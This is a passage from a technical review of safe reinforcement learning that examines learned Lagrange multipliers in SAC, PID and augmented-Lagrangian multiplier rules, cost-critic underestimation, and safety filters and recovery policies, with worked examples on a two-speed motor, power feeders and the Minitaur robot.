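The fixed-penalty runs also seem to have stopped short of their own best policies. If each violation costs $1, the policies trained with the learned multiplier have total costs of $126.58, $42.39 and $57.43, while the policies that SAC trained for this objective have total costs of $128.30, $45.89 and $59.10. A better choice of penalty can't explain the difference, since the objective is the same. A penalty that starts at zero and rises slowly may make learning easier, because the policy can learn to run the feeder cheaply before violations are heavily penalized. The difference could also be chance. These were all simulations,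 and starting the penalty at zero would be a poor idea on a live network, where early violations would affect real customers. Later grid studies have tested the approach on larger and more varied systems.

### Learning to walk on a real robot

Ha and colleagues worked with a physical robot, the Minitaur, which Haarnoja and colleagues had earlier taught to walk with plain SAC. That earlier training took two hours for a single gait, and a person had to step in hundreds of times because the robot kept walking out of its training area or falling over. Getting up after each fall took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole attempt at walking, and repeated falls can damage the motors.

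Ha and colleagues dealt with the two problems separately. To keep the robot in its area, they trained it on several tasks, such as walking forward and backward, each with its own policy, critics and replay buffer. Before each attempt, a scheduler checks the robot's position and picks the task that should move it back toward the centre. This works once a partly trained policy moves the robot even slightly in the right direction, which usually took 10 to 20 attempts. The system ends an attempt early if the robot nears the edge.

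To reduce falls, they added a constraint on the tilt of the body. With pitch p (nose up or down) and roll q (leaning sideways), the safety value at each step is

f = min(15° − |p|, 30° − |q|)

Here f is the margin remaining before the robot tilts too far, and its expected value must not be negative. In the terms used so far, the cost is −f and the limit is zero. Unlike a count of violations, this cost can be negative, so λ can fall as well as rise.

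The constraint limits average tilt, so a robot that stays upright most of the time can satisfy it and still fall occasionally. A level robot is 15° below the limit, so two level steps offset one step at a pitch of 45°.

The signal for λ also changed slowly. The published update draws new actions from the current policy, but these don't affect the margin, which depends only on the body's tilt, already part of the stored state. λ therefore followed the average tilt over the whole buffer, including the poor first attempts.

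#### Results on the robot

The robot learned to walk forward and backward in 1.5 hours on flat ground, in an area of 5 by 2 metres, with about 60,000 steps for each gait. Two of the three runs needed no human help. In the third, somebody had to free the robot from a corner twice. A longer session taught it four skills, including turning left and right, with 320,000 steps in all.

The robot needed more training time on more difficult surfaces, taking 5.5 hours on a soft foam mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats with crevices that caught its feet. People had to reset it 20 to 30 times on these surfaces, which Ha and colleagues attribute largely to the smaller training areas.

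Other parts of the system probably did more than the multiplier to reduce the need for human help. A hand-designed controller stood the robot up after ordinary falls without a person's help, and an overhead rig kept the cables from tangling. The remaining interventions were needed mainly because the robot got stuck at the edge of its area, which the scheduler was meant to prevent. Ha and colleagues attribute the faster learning to updating the policy after every step instead of only between episodes.

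The effects of the scheduler and the constraint were measured only in simulation, with five random seeds. Across three sizes of training area, the robot left the area 5% to 10% as often with scheduling as with a single task. With the constraint, the robot fell about 40 times while learning a successful gait, compared with over 100 times for SAC without any safety term.

If the real robot benefited equally, avoiding 60 or more falls would have saved at least 12 minutes of getting up and considerable wear, which is useful in a run of an hour and a half. But 40 falls is still a lot for a robot heavier or more fragile than the 7-kilogram Minitaur, and research on larger robots has had to reduce the number much further.

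### Learned multipliers and tuned penalties

Both papers also compared the learned multiplier with fixed penalties. On the feeders, the learned multiplier did slightly better than any fixed penalty that Wang and colleagues tried. But Ha and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated robot fell less often with a fixed weight of 1.0 than with the learned multiplier. A weight of 100 was too high, and the robot lost much of its reward.

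In theory, the learned multiplier should have no advantage over the best fixed penalty. Once λ stops changing, the actor maximises r − λc for a constant λ, just as it would if a designer had chosen that value at the start. Any difference in the final policy must come from what happened earlier in training, as it may have on the feeders, or from the designer choosing a worse value.

The robot's result probably has more to do with the choice of constraint. Once the average tilt is within the limit, λ decreases and the robot gains little from standing any straighter. A fixed weight of 1.0 keeps rewarding further reductions in tilt, which presumably lead to fewer falls. Ha and colleagues judged the two approaches by the number of falls, which the constraint limited only indirectly. A cost of 1 per fall, with a limit on the expected number, would have made the test fairer, though falls are rare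 enough that the cost critic would have had far less to learn from.

The difficulty of guessing a penalty weight is clearer with the feeders than with the robot. A weight of 0.1 left about 69 violations a week on the 4-bus feeder but only about 8 on the 123-bus feeder. With the learned multiplier, Wang and colleagues used the same limit, starting value and step size on all three feeders and got almost no violations on any of them. They did set the temperature separately for the largest feeder, so the procedure still involved some tuning.

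Trying ten penalty weights in a simulator takes only computing time, and the search may well find one that does as well as a learned multiplier. Ha and colleagues found their weight of 1.0 that way. On the real robot, testing each weight would have required another hour and a half of walking, and in simulation the robot fell more than 100 times during the run with no penalty.

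## Unstable multipliers and misjudged costs, 2020 to 2026

Learning the multiplier λ removes the need to search for a penalty weight, but only if λ settles near a useful value. In practice λ often oscillates because it responds to violations only after they happen. In off-policy learners such as SAC, the cost critics also tend to underestimate costs, so λ can fall while the machine is still over its limit. Most of the remedies since 2020 come from control engineering and older optimisation methods.

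### How the multiplier oscillates

A short calculation for the two-speed motor, which should run fast a quarter of the time, shows the oscillation. It assumes a step size of 0.5, no entropy bonus, and a learner that finds the best policy for each λ before λ changes again.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Cost | Reward | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Fast | 1 | 1 | +0.375 |
| 2 | 0.875 | Slow | 0 | 0.4 | −0.125 |
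| 3 | 0.75 | Slow | 0 | 0.4 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.625 | Slow | 0 | 0.4 | −0.125 |

After round 4, λ is back at 0.5 and the cycle starts again. The average cost is 0.25 and the average reward is 0.55, exactly the constrained optimum, but no single round uses the optimal policy. Stopping training in round 1 leaves a policy that runs the motor at four times its limit, and stopping in any other round leaves one whose reward is 27% below the constrained optimum. A smaller step doesn't stop the policy from switching between these two extremes, although a step of 0.05 keeps λ in a band about 0.04 wide.

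Entropy can damp the cycle. With temperature α, the share of fast steps falls smoothly as λ rises, and at the right share of 0.25 its slope is −0.25 × 0.75/α, or −0.1875/α. If λ is off by a small error e, the next update turns the error into

(1 − 0.1875·η/α)·e

The error shrinks only if η × 0.1875/α is below 2. With η = 0.5, α must exceed about 0.047. At α = 0.1, λ goes from 0.5 to 0.741, 0.714 and 0.710, and stays there. At α = 0.05, the error changes sign every round and shrinks by only an eighth each time. At α = 0.01, λ cycles between about 0.54 and 0.91. SAC usually adjusts α during training, so a run can be stable at first and start oscillating once α falls too low.

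This calculation assumes that the learner re-optimises the policy in every round. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that entropy has no such effect while the policy is fixed, because its entropy is then constant. The exact minimiser over λ still jumps from zero to the largest permitted value as soon as the cost exceeds the limit. Dual ascent avoids this jump by taking small steps, but a real actor also takes small steps, and its delay is another source of oscillation.

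### Guarantees for the average and for the last policy

Many convergence theorems don't rule out a cycle like the motor's. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the guarantees for methods that update policy and multiplier together typically apply to a mixture policy, where the operator stores every policy from training, picks one at random and runs it. The mixture meets the motor's limit in expectation, but if 100 such motors each ran a policy picked this way, about 25 would run hot all the time.

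*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same gap as a cancellation of errors. The usual measure, weak regret, adds up J_c − d over all training episodes, so a very cautious episode offsets a dangerous one. Strong regret adds up only the violations. After 1,000 rounds of the motor's cycle, the weak regret for cost is zero and the strong regret is 187.5. If strong regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any given amount shrinks toward zero, but a bound on weak regret doesn't imply this.

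Müller and colleagues proved such a square-root bound, up to logarithmic factors, for a Lagrangian method on problems with finitely many states and actions. This partly settled a question that Efroni and colleagues had posed in 2020. The algorithm needs a policy that is strictly within the limit, and a lower bound on how far within the limit it is. It first runs that policy to learn how the system behaves, then explores. Müller and colleagues suggest that for a racing car, the policy could be a slow driver that stays well inside the track.

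Lu and colleagues instead prove that the final policy converges. Their method adds an entropy bonus and shrinks λ slightly at every update. On a problem with two actions, much like the motor, it converged while a standard method kept oscillating. The guaranteed convergence is slow, since the number of policy updates grows as 1/ε^3.5 for a target error ε. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many updates, or about four times as many in a version that nearly solves the inner problem before each change of λ. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies the same entropy bonus and shrinking of λ to learning by trial and error. One variant keeps all its old data and adds one new run per update.

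Shrinking λ leaves a constraint violation at equilibrium, because only a violation can push λ back up by as much as it shrinks. If each update multiplies λ by 1 − 0.01η, the motor with α = 0.1 settles at a cost of about 0.257 instead of 0.25. That small excess is worth accepting for a policy that stays steady. Lu and colleagues' theorems cover only tables and policies built on fixed features, so they give reason to expect, but do not prove, that the same stabilisers help SAC's neural networks.

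### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the oscillation as a control problem. Dual ascent adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost well below the limit before λ can come down.

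The motor makes this concrete if the actor changes p, the share of fast steps, only gradually. Suppose p changes at the rate 0.6 − λ, which is the net gain from one more fast step, and λ changes at the rate η(p − 0.25). Together these give

p″ = −η(p − 0.25)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so the oscillation never dies out. Adding a term β(p − 0.25) directly to λ puts −βp′ on the right-hand side, which damps the oscillation as friction would. An entropy bonus also damps it.

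The full rule has three terms, proportional, integral and derivative (PID):

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the current violation, J_c − d. I is the running sum of Δ, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. With K_P and K_D at zero, the update is essentially ordinary dual ascent.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost over three updates is 45, 35 and 15. With K_I = 0.01, the integral term alone gives λ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so λ is as high at the third update, when the cost is under the limit, as it was at the first. Adding a proportional gain of 0.01 changes the sequence to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The derivative term can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20, a K_D of 0.02 adds 0.2 to λ. The integral term is still necessary because the other two are zero when the cost stays exactly at the limit, where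 λ usually has to be positive.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on Safety Gym, a suite Ray and colleagues released in 2019. Its robots range from a point to a four-legged "Doggo" with 12 joints. They move across an open floor toward goals or buttons, and contact with hazards incurs a cost. Hazards appear in random places at the start of each 1,000-step episode, often on the way to the goal. The robot senses the hazards only coarsely, through something like a laser scanner.

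The base algorithm was PPO. With integral control alone, a larger K_I reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, but λ then swung between extremes and the return fell. Adding a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 damped most oscillations at every K_I above 0.0001 and kept returns fairly high at every K_I below 0.1. It also lowered the total violation during training on all four tasks over most of that range. On a task where the Doggo presses buttons, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

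The gains still depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the correct λ grows tenfold, and the same gains take much longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives the two equal weight. Learning curves were then nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

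#### Disturbance rejection

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, generalised the PID rule with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). This technique combines everything unknown about a system into one disturbance, estimates it continuously and cancels it. Their method models the cost's acceleration as a disturbance f minus λ. The paper prints a plus sign, but its final rule is consistent with a minus. An observer compares the actual acceleration with what λ alone would produce and attributes the difference to f. The observer's gain ω sets how fast the estimate follows f.

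The method also replaces the fixed limit d with a moving target r, which starts at the current cost and slides smoothly to d. For instance, if a policy starts with a steady cost of 60, the limit is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the target is about 51 at time 10 and 26 at time 50. With e = J_c − r, the resulting rule is

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)·e + (k_d + ω)·e′ + ωk_p·∫e − r″

Once r has reached d, this is a PID rule whose three gains all depend on ω. In practice, the method therefore adds two things to PID control, a moving target and an automatic choice of ω based on how erratically the cost has moved so far. An ablation supports both. With PPO on a race-car task, the cost exceeded the limit for 79% of training under PID control and 33% under the full method. It exceeded the limit for 65% of training without the moving target and 54% without the automatic choice of ω.

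Zhang and colleagues tested two off-policy base algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and two on-policy ones, PPO and TRPO. They did not test SAC, which is closely related to DDPG and TD3. Each cell gives the share of training spent over the limit with plain dual ascent, PID and ADRC.

| Base algorithm | Car pushing a box | Race car driving to goals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68%, 62%, 42% | 81%, 72%, 47% |
| TRPO | 55%, 45%, 29% | 64%, 49%, 34% |
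| DDPG | 66%, 52%, 47% | 71%, 72%, 68% |
| TD3 | 81%, 70%, 41% | 75%, 73%, 71% |

Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of around 20 percentage points for PPO on the race car. Even so, the off-policy results on the race car stand out because the choice of rule for λ made almost no difference. One plausible reason is that a better rule can't help much if the cost critic gives the actor inaccurate estimates.

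Instead of updating λ gradually, Yu and colleagues recompute it from a batch of recent episodes by minimising a function with a unique minimum, so λ changes continuously with the costs. λ rises when the sum of two averages of the episodes' costs exceeds d. One is a plain average, and the other gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. The penalty can therefore start before any violation. If all episodes cost the same, it starts once that cost exceeds half the limit, which may be needlessly strict. The method recovers the exact constrained optimum only if one of its hyperparameters matches a value that depends on the unknown optimal multiplier. The method has PPO and SAC versions. On HASARD, a benchmark where the agent sees only camera images, the PPO version beat the human baseline's mean reward in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the cost budgets.

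### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian, a method from the 1960s, changes the objective as well as the multiplier. It adds a quadratic penalty of strength ρ:

L_ρ = J_r − λ(J_c − d) − (ρ/2)(J_c − d)²

If the cost is further below the limit than λ/ρ, both penalty terms drop out and only the reward counts.

On the motor, the quadratic term removes the cycle even without entropy. The best share of fast steps is now 0.25 + (0.6 − λ)/ρ, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the motor runs fast 35% of the time. The method's standard update, which uses ρ as the step size, then raises λ from 0.5 to 0.6, and the best share becomes 0.25. At λ = 0.6, every mixture of the two speeds is equally good under the plain Lagrangian, but the quadratic term makes the 25% share the only maximum.

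The drawback is that the inner problem is no longer ordinary reinforcement learning, since no reward paid step by step adds up to the square of an expected total. Müller and colleagues, whose algorithm uses this method, therefore need a special solver. Deep-learning versions need only the gradient, which looks just like the old one with λ replaced by

λ̃ = max(0, λ + ρ(J_c − d))

Here λ is built from past violations, and the second part is proportional to the current violation. This is PI control, the PID rule without its derivative term. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that the two methods are equivalent, so the augmented Lagrangian method's guarantees also apply to PI control. The paper limits this claim to algorithms that take a single gradient step on the policy per multiplier update. The claim therefore doesn't cover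 a version of SAC that changes λ once per episode, after hundreds of actor steps.

### How sensitive the results are to the multiplier

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) measured how return and cost vary with λ. The study used Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym that keeps its navigation tasks and adds tasks in which robots run under a speed limit. On each of four navigation tasks for the point robot, the researchers trained PPO for 10 million steps with 25 fixed multipliers and ten random seeds, then plotted return and cost against λ.

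Only values close to the best multiplier gave high returns within the limit. The nearly straight plots of return against cost help explain this. For the motor, the line is exactly straight. Each extra unit of cost adds 0.6 of reward, so a tiny change in λ can move the best policy from one end of the line to the other. With a strongly curved frontier, the best policy would be less sensitive to λ, because each value would select a different point on the curve.

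A 2026 revision extended the study to eight tasks, 30 million steps and more than one cost limit, and rescaled the gradients as Stooke and colleagues had proposed. These were the best fixed multipliers:

| Task | Limit 10 | Limit 25 | Limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.07 | 0.80 | – |
| Goal | 4.67 | 2.31 | – |
| Button | 7.95 | 4.33 | – |
| Push | 2.24 | 0.73 | – |
| Hopper | – | 1.11 | 0.07 |
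| Walker | – | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| Half-cheetah | – | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Ant | – | 1.28 | 0.61 |

Even with rescaled gradients, the best penalty at a limit of 25 differed by a factor of six between tasks. Tightening the limit always raised the best penalty, as theory predicts, but by very different amounts. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 multiplied it by about 1.3 on Circle and by 3 on Push. Lowering the limit from 400 to 25 roughly doubled it for the ant and multiplied it by about 16 for the hopper. Designers therefore can't easily convert a good penalty for one limit into a good penalty for another.

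In the 2025 comparison, plain dual ascent matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and earned more reward on Button and Push. With the learned multiplier, the robot first learned to earn reward and then corrected its cost, whereas a fixed penalty made it cautious from the start. The feeder experiments of Wang and colleagues had shown signs of the same benefit, but learning the multiplier also leads to more violations early in training.

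PI control gave mixed results. Each cell below shows the best return with the cost within the limit, then the share of time the cost was over the limit after first reaching it.

| Task | Plain dual ascent | PI control |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99, 44.7% | 47.82, 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76, 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 5.23, 24.4% | 4.17, 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04, 20.8% | 3.63, 2.2% |

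Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning and moves the stability problem elsewhere instead of solving it. However, they tried only one setting, with both gains at 0.0001, while Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. At 0.0001, a cost 25 over the limit adds only 0.0025 to λ, so the proportional term had almost no effect. The integral gain was also 350 times smaller than the step size of plain dual ascent. At that rate, λ would take 1,600 updates, or 32 million steps, to reach 4, which probably explains the failure on Goal. The comparison therefore shows that a badly chosen PI controller can do worse than plain dual ascent, but it is weak evidence about a well-tuned one.

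The revision also includes a small test of SAC-Lagrangian on Circle, with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds. PPO got more return than SAC for the same cost. However, SAC's temperature was 0.00001, which left it with practically no entropy bonus, and one task is too few to rank the two algorithms. SAC's return-cost frontier had a different shape from PPO's, which suggests that multipliers tuned for PPO won't carry over to SAC.

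### Why off-policy learners underestimate cost

A SAC-Lagrangian actor favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, even if the critic's errors average to zero. Suppose five actions all have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The lowest of the five estimates is 8 unless all five are too high, so on average it is about 8.1.

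The backup then spreads the error to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, a bias introduced at every step can accumulate to about 100 times its per-step size. Training on old data makes the critic's errors larger, because that data contains few examples of what the current policy does.

Errors in the reward critic do less harm than errors in the cost critic. If the reward critic overrates every action by the same amount, the ranking of actions doesn't change. The cost estimate must also be accurate in absolute terms when an algorithm compares it with d to update λ, because a small error near the limit is enough to move λ in the wrong direction. OmniSafe avoids this by updating λ from costs measured over whole episodes, but the actor still favors actions whose costs the critic underestimates.

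*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) noted that Lagrangian methods depend on accurate estimates from the current policy and are therefore hard to use off-policy. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared the cost critic of SAC-Lagrangian with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes on two tasks. The critic greatly underestimated the cost, and the policy often broke the limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) attributes the poor safety of off-policy methods with PID multipliers to the same underestimation, which fits the race-car results above.

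#### Conservative cost estimates

The simplest remedy, which Wang and colleagues used on the feeders, is to train two cost critics and take the larger estimate. In the example with five actions, this raises the average of the lowest estimate from 8.1 to about 8.9. With only two actions, the average would be 10.25, which is slightly too high instead of too low. A correction that is enough for a few actions is therefore too weak for a robot with continuous actions, which has a great many to choose from.

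Wu and colleagues train four to six cost critics from different starting weights and use

mean estimate + k × standard deviation

With two critics and k = 1, this is exactly the larger of their two estimates. The critics tend to disagree about actions with little data, so the actor avoids those actions. Each critic learns from its own target network, so the added caution does not enter the targets and accumulate there.

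Too much caution lowers reward because it keeps the policy well inside the limit. Wu and colleagues therefore combine the cautious estimate with the augmented Lagrangian in a method called conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL). The quadratic term keeps the policy from swinging back and forth, so the robot gathers most of its data close to the limit. The critics' estimates come to agree there, which shrinks the added margin and lets the policy move closer to the true limit.

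CAL, which is built on SAC, reached a higher reward with fewer violations than three other off-policy methods, including SAC with a PID multiplier. These tests covered Safety Gym tasks and speed-limited robots, over six seeds. CAL also matched the rewards of on-policy methods that used 5 million steps, while using far fewer steps itself. When k was set to 0, CAL never ended up within the limit on two of the button tasks, and without the quadratic term its performance oscillated severely.

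Part of CAL's speed comes from making 20 learning updates per robot step on most tasks, more than the other methods make by default. When Wu and colleagues gave the other methods more updates on two tasks, those methods earned higher rewards but didn't violate the limit any less. Wu and colleagues still had to tune the strength of CAL's quadratic term, setting it to 10 on most tasks and 1,000 on the half-cheetah and the humanoid.

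CAL was also tested on a live advertising platform, where the policy set bids for a week at a time and each advertiser had a minimum return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL missed that minimum 17% of the time, compared with 20% to 23% for the other methods, and brought in more than twice the payments of the next best. It still outperformed the other methods outside a simulator, but a 17% miss rate would be unacceptable for most physical limits.

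### When entropy and safety conflict

Entropy steadies the multiplier, but the way SAC controls entropy can also force constraint violations. Haarnoja and colleagues introduced the target entropy as a minimum. Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, observes that automatic temperature tuning makes the target an equality in practice, because α usually keeps falling until the policy is no more random than the target. The policy is therefore about as random as the designer prescribed, whether or not the task can tolerate that much randomness.

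Suppose the motor's cost limit drops from 0.25 to 0.1 while the entropy target stays at 0.56. A motor that runs fast at most 10% of the time has an entropy of at most 0.33. To reach 0.56, it has to run fast at least 25% of the time. No policy satisfies both requirements, so λ rises because the cost is too high, and α rises because the entropy is too low. With equal step sizes, the motor ends up running fast about 20% of the time, twice its limit. Both multipliers keep growing, and the reward has less and less influence on the policy.

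In a larger task the conflict may be milder, because SAC averages the entropy over many states. A robot can move precisely near a wall and more randomly in the open. But a single α gives randomness the same weight in every state, and if most of the task requires precision, the remaining states are too few to make up for it. The usual target allows a spread of nearly a fifth of each motor's range, which is a lot for a robot on a narrow ledge.

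Kobayashi's modification lets the target vary from state to state but never fall below the minimum. It made simulated robots more robust to disturbances, but those tasks had no cost limit, so the results don't show how it affects safety. When a cost limit is tight, the minimum itself must be lower. On the motor, a lower α then requires smaller steps in λ. At α = 0.01 and the original limit, the multiplier is stable only if η is below about 0.11.

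Turning off the randomness after training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The motor's most likely action at the optimum is to run slowly, so a controller that always picks it incurs no cost but earns a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.55. If the optimum were to run fast 60% of the time, always picking the most likely action would run the motor fast all the time and break the limit. The multiplier regulates the cost of the random policy, so the deterministic policy needs its own test before use.

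## Preventing violations during training and in operation, 2020 to 2026

A better rule for λ shortens the time a policy spends over its limit, but it can't prevent the first violations, because dual ascent raises λ only after the algorithm has measured or estimated a cost above the limit. Suppose the two-speed motor starts with λ = 0 and a step size of 0.05. While the motor runs fast constantly, its cost is four times the limit and λ rises by 0.0375 per update, so λ takes 16 updates to reach 0.6.

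Starting with a high λ gives limited protection early in training, because SAC-Lagrangian multiplies λ by the output of the cost critic, which is arbitrary until the critic has been trained. A λ of 1,000 then pushes the actor hard in an arbitrary direction. The critic learns which actions lead to falls only from transitions in which the robot falls. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* warns that SAC-Lagrangian finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then.

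To prevent the first violation, the learner needs knowledge that it can't yet have gained from operating the machine. It can get that knowledge from practice where failures do little harm, or from a model of how the machine responds to each action.

### Learning about danger in a safer setting

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a cost critic on an easier version of the task, where failures do no harm, and then use it to screen actions in the harder version. The critic estimates the chance of a future failure, such as a fall, and an episode ends when one happens:

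Q_c(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state, otherwise γ_c·E[Q_c(s′, a′)]

Before each step, the policy draws several candidate actions. The screen discards those with Q_c above a threshold ε, and the policy picks among the rest. If none is left, the robot takes the candidate with the lowest Q_c.

The discount factor γ_c gives distant failures less weight. With γ_c = 0.9, a failure guaranteed to occur 22 steps ahead has a value of just under 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 would allow it. The threshold is therefore close to a true failure probability only when γ_c is close to 1.

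Old data can make such a critic overestimate risk. If a random policy follows a safe action with unsafe ones, the critic learns to rate the safe action as dangerous too. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent runs of the screened policy rather than on SAC's whole replay buffer. During pre-training they also favor actions just under the threshold, because these give the most information about where the boundary lies.

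Every policy in the new task provably stays within the threshold under four assumptions. The critic must be exact, and its training data must cover every state and action that comes up later. Every safe state must have an action that can lead to another safe state. Any action that can cause an immediate failure must do so with a probability above ε. Coverage is probably the hardest to achieve, since a new task tends to take the robot to new states. The published loop for the second phase also does not update the critic, so the critic's mistakes would persist.

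In simulation, the screen reduced failures but did not eliminate them. An agent learning to cross between two lava pits fell into one in 1% of attempts. A simulated Minitaur that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, and plain SAC fell about three times as often. Learning was also steadier with the screen, because SAC kept losing performance when it tried policies that made the robot fall. In a third task, turning a cube with a five-fingered hand, the screened policy dropped the cube less than any other method but ended with a lower score than SAC, apparently because the screen was too cautious.

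#### A second policy for emergencies

Discarding risky actions works only if the policy also proposes safe ones. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a separate recovery policy to a SAC task policy that is trained only to maximise reward. When the task policy proposes an action with Q_c above the threshold, the recovery policy, which is trained to minimise Q_c, chooses the action instead.

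The researchers pre-trained the cost critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, they produced these by placing the agent in various spots and steering it at the nearest obstacle. The method therefore still involves violations, but it shifts many of them to a stage when people are in control. In a simulated task where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough. The method did far worse without pre-training, but freezing the critic and recovery policy after pre-training hurt performance comparatively little.

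The comparison included SAC with a learned multiplier, which used the same pre-trained critic, so its weaker results can't be explained by a lack of pre-training. Overriding individual actions worked better than adding the critic's estimate to the actor's loss. In simulation, overriding achieved a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The ratio was 3 times as high on a real da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, but that test had only three runs per method.

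This ratio doesn't show an operator how many violations occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues add one to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so 99 successes with 9 violations score 10, and so do 9 successes with no violations. They report that their method generally had fewer violations at a similar success rate. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. On the block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did much better than one that only followed the critic's gradient.

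#### A guide trained without a reward

*Guided Safe Exploration* trains a complete policy, the guide, before the final task is chosen. It uses SAC-Lagrangian to keep the guide within the cost limit and rewards it for moving as far as possible at each step, so that it explores. In the final task, a new policy, the student, starts every episode. As soon as the robot incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also earns a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to take. This bonus is weighted by the current Lagrange multiplier, so the student imitates the guide most when the student's own cost is too high.

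On three Safety Gym tasks, with ten seeds each, this method kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. The only other method to do so had an expert policy for the final task. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit early in the two simpler tasks and never met it in the hardest one, where hazards appear in new places in every episode. Pre-training SAC-Lagrangian and then continuing to train it on the new task didn't help, probably because the old reward critic was slow to adapt.

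Taking over after the first cost makes sense when the limit allows several small costs per episode, but it is too late if the first cost is a fall that breaks the robot. The method also assumes that actions have the same safety consequences in both settings. Its results don't count violations during the guide's training, although one guide can be reused for many later tasks.

### Projecting an action onto a limit

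A safety filter doesn't need a second policy if a model can predict how each action affects the next cost. Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, trace one version to Dalal and colleagues, who in 2018 learned a linear model for this purpose:

next cost ≈ c + g·a

Here c is the current cost and g is the slope, the amount by which each unit of action raises the next cost. If the policy proposes a₀, the filter executes the closest action that keeps the prediction within a limit d:

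a = a₀ − g·max(0, c + g·a₀ − d)/(g·g)

Suppose a motor's temperature reading is 0.8, the limit is 1, and each unit of drive raises the next reading by 0.5. The policy proposes an action of 1, which would bring the reading to 1.3. This is 0.3 too high, so the filter lowers the action by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The motor receives an action of 0.4, which brings the predicted reading to 1. With several motors, the formula changes each motor's action in proportion to its effect on the reading. The limit applies at every step, which is stricter than a CMDP's limit on the expected total.

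The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the slope. If the true slope is 0.6, an action of 0.4 brings the reading to 1.04. Projection puts actions exactly on the boundary, so any underestimate of the cost causes a violation. An engineer could assume a slope of 0.6 from the start, but the filter would then allow only 0.33, which loses some performance if the slope is really 0.5.

Sometimes no action is safe. If the reading has reached 1.6 and actions range from −1 (full cooling) to 1, the lowest possible next reading is 1.1, which is still unsafe, so the filter can only choose the least harmful action. A filter that looks one step ahead may also detect a danger too late to avoid it. For example, a car can be at a permitted distance from a wall but already moving too fast to stop. Feasibility functions estimate whether any sequence of later actions can still prevent a violation.

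### Learning from actions the policy did not choose

A filter also complicates learning, because the machine may execute a different action from the one the policy proposed. Suppose the policy proposes an action of 1, the filter changes it to 0.4, and SAC stores the executed action, 0.4. The stored transition is accurate, but the reward critic gets no data about actions above 0.4, so its estimate for an action of 1 may be far too high. If it is, the actor keeps proposing 1, and no new data corrects the estimate because the filter changes the action to 0.4 each time.

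Recovery RL instead stores the proposed action for the task policy, treating the filter as part of the machine. The reward critic then learns what happens after each proposal. The cost critic must evaluate the actions themselves, so it learns from a second buffer of executed actions. When Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the task policy on executed actions, it rarely completed the task.

This relabelling has side effects in SAC. In the temperature example, every proposal from 0.4 to 1 has the same result, so the critic becomes flat over that range and gives the actor no gradient toward lower proposals. A policy that spreads its proposals evenly between −1 and 1 executes exactly 0.4 in 30% of steps but receives the entropy bonus for the full spread. The policy also still needs the filter after training, because without it a proposal of 1 would go straight to the motor.

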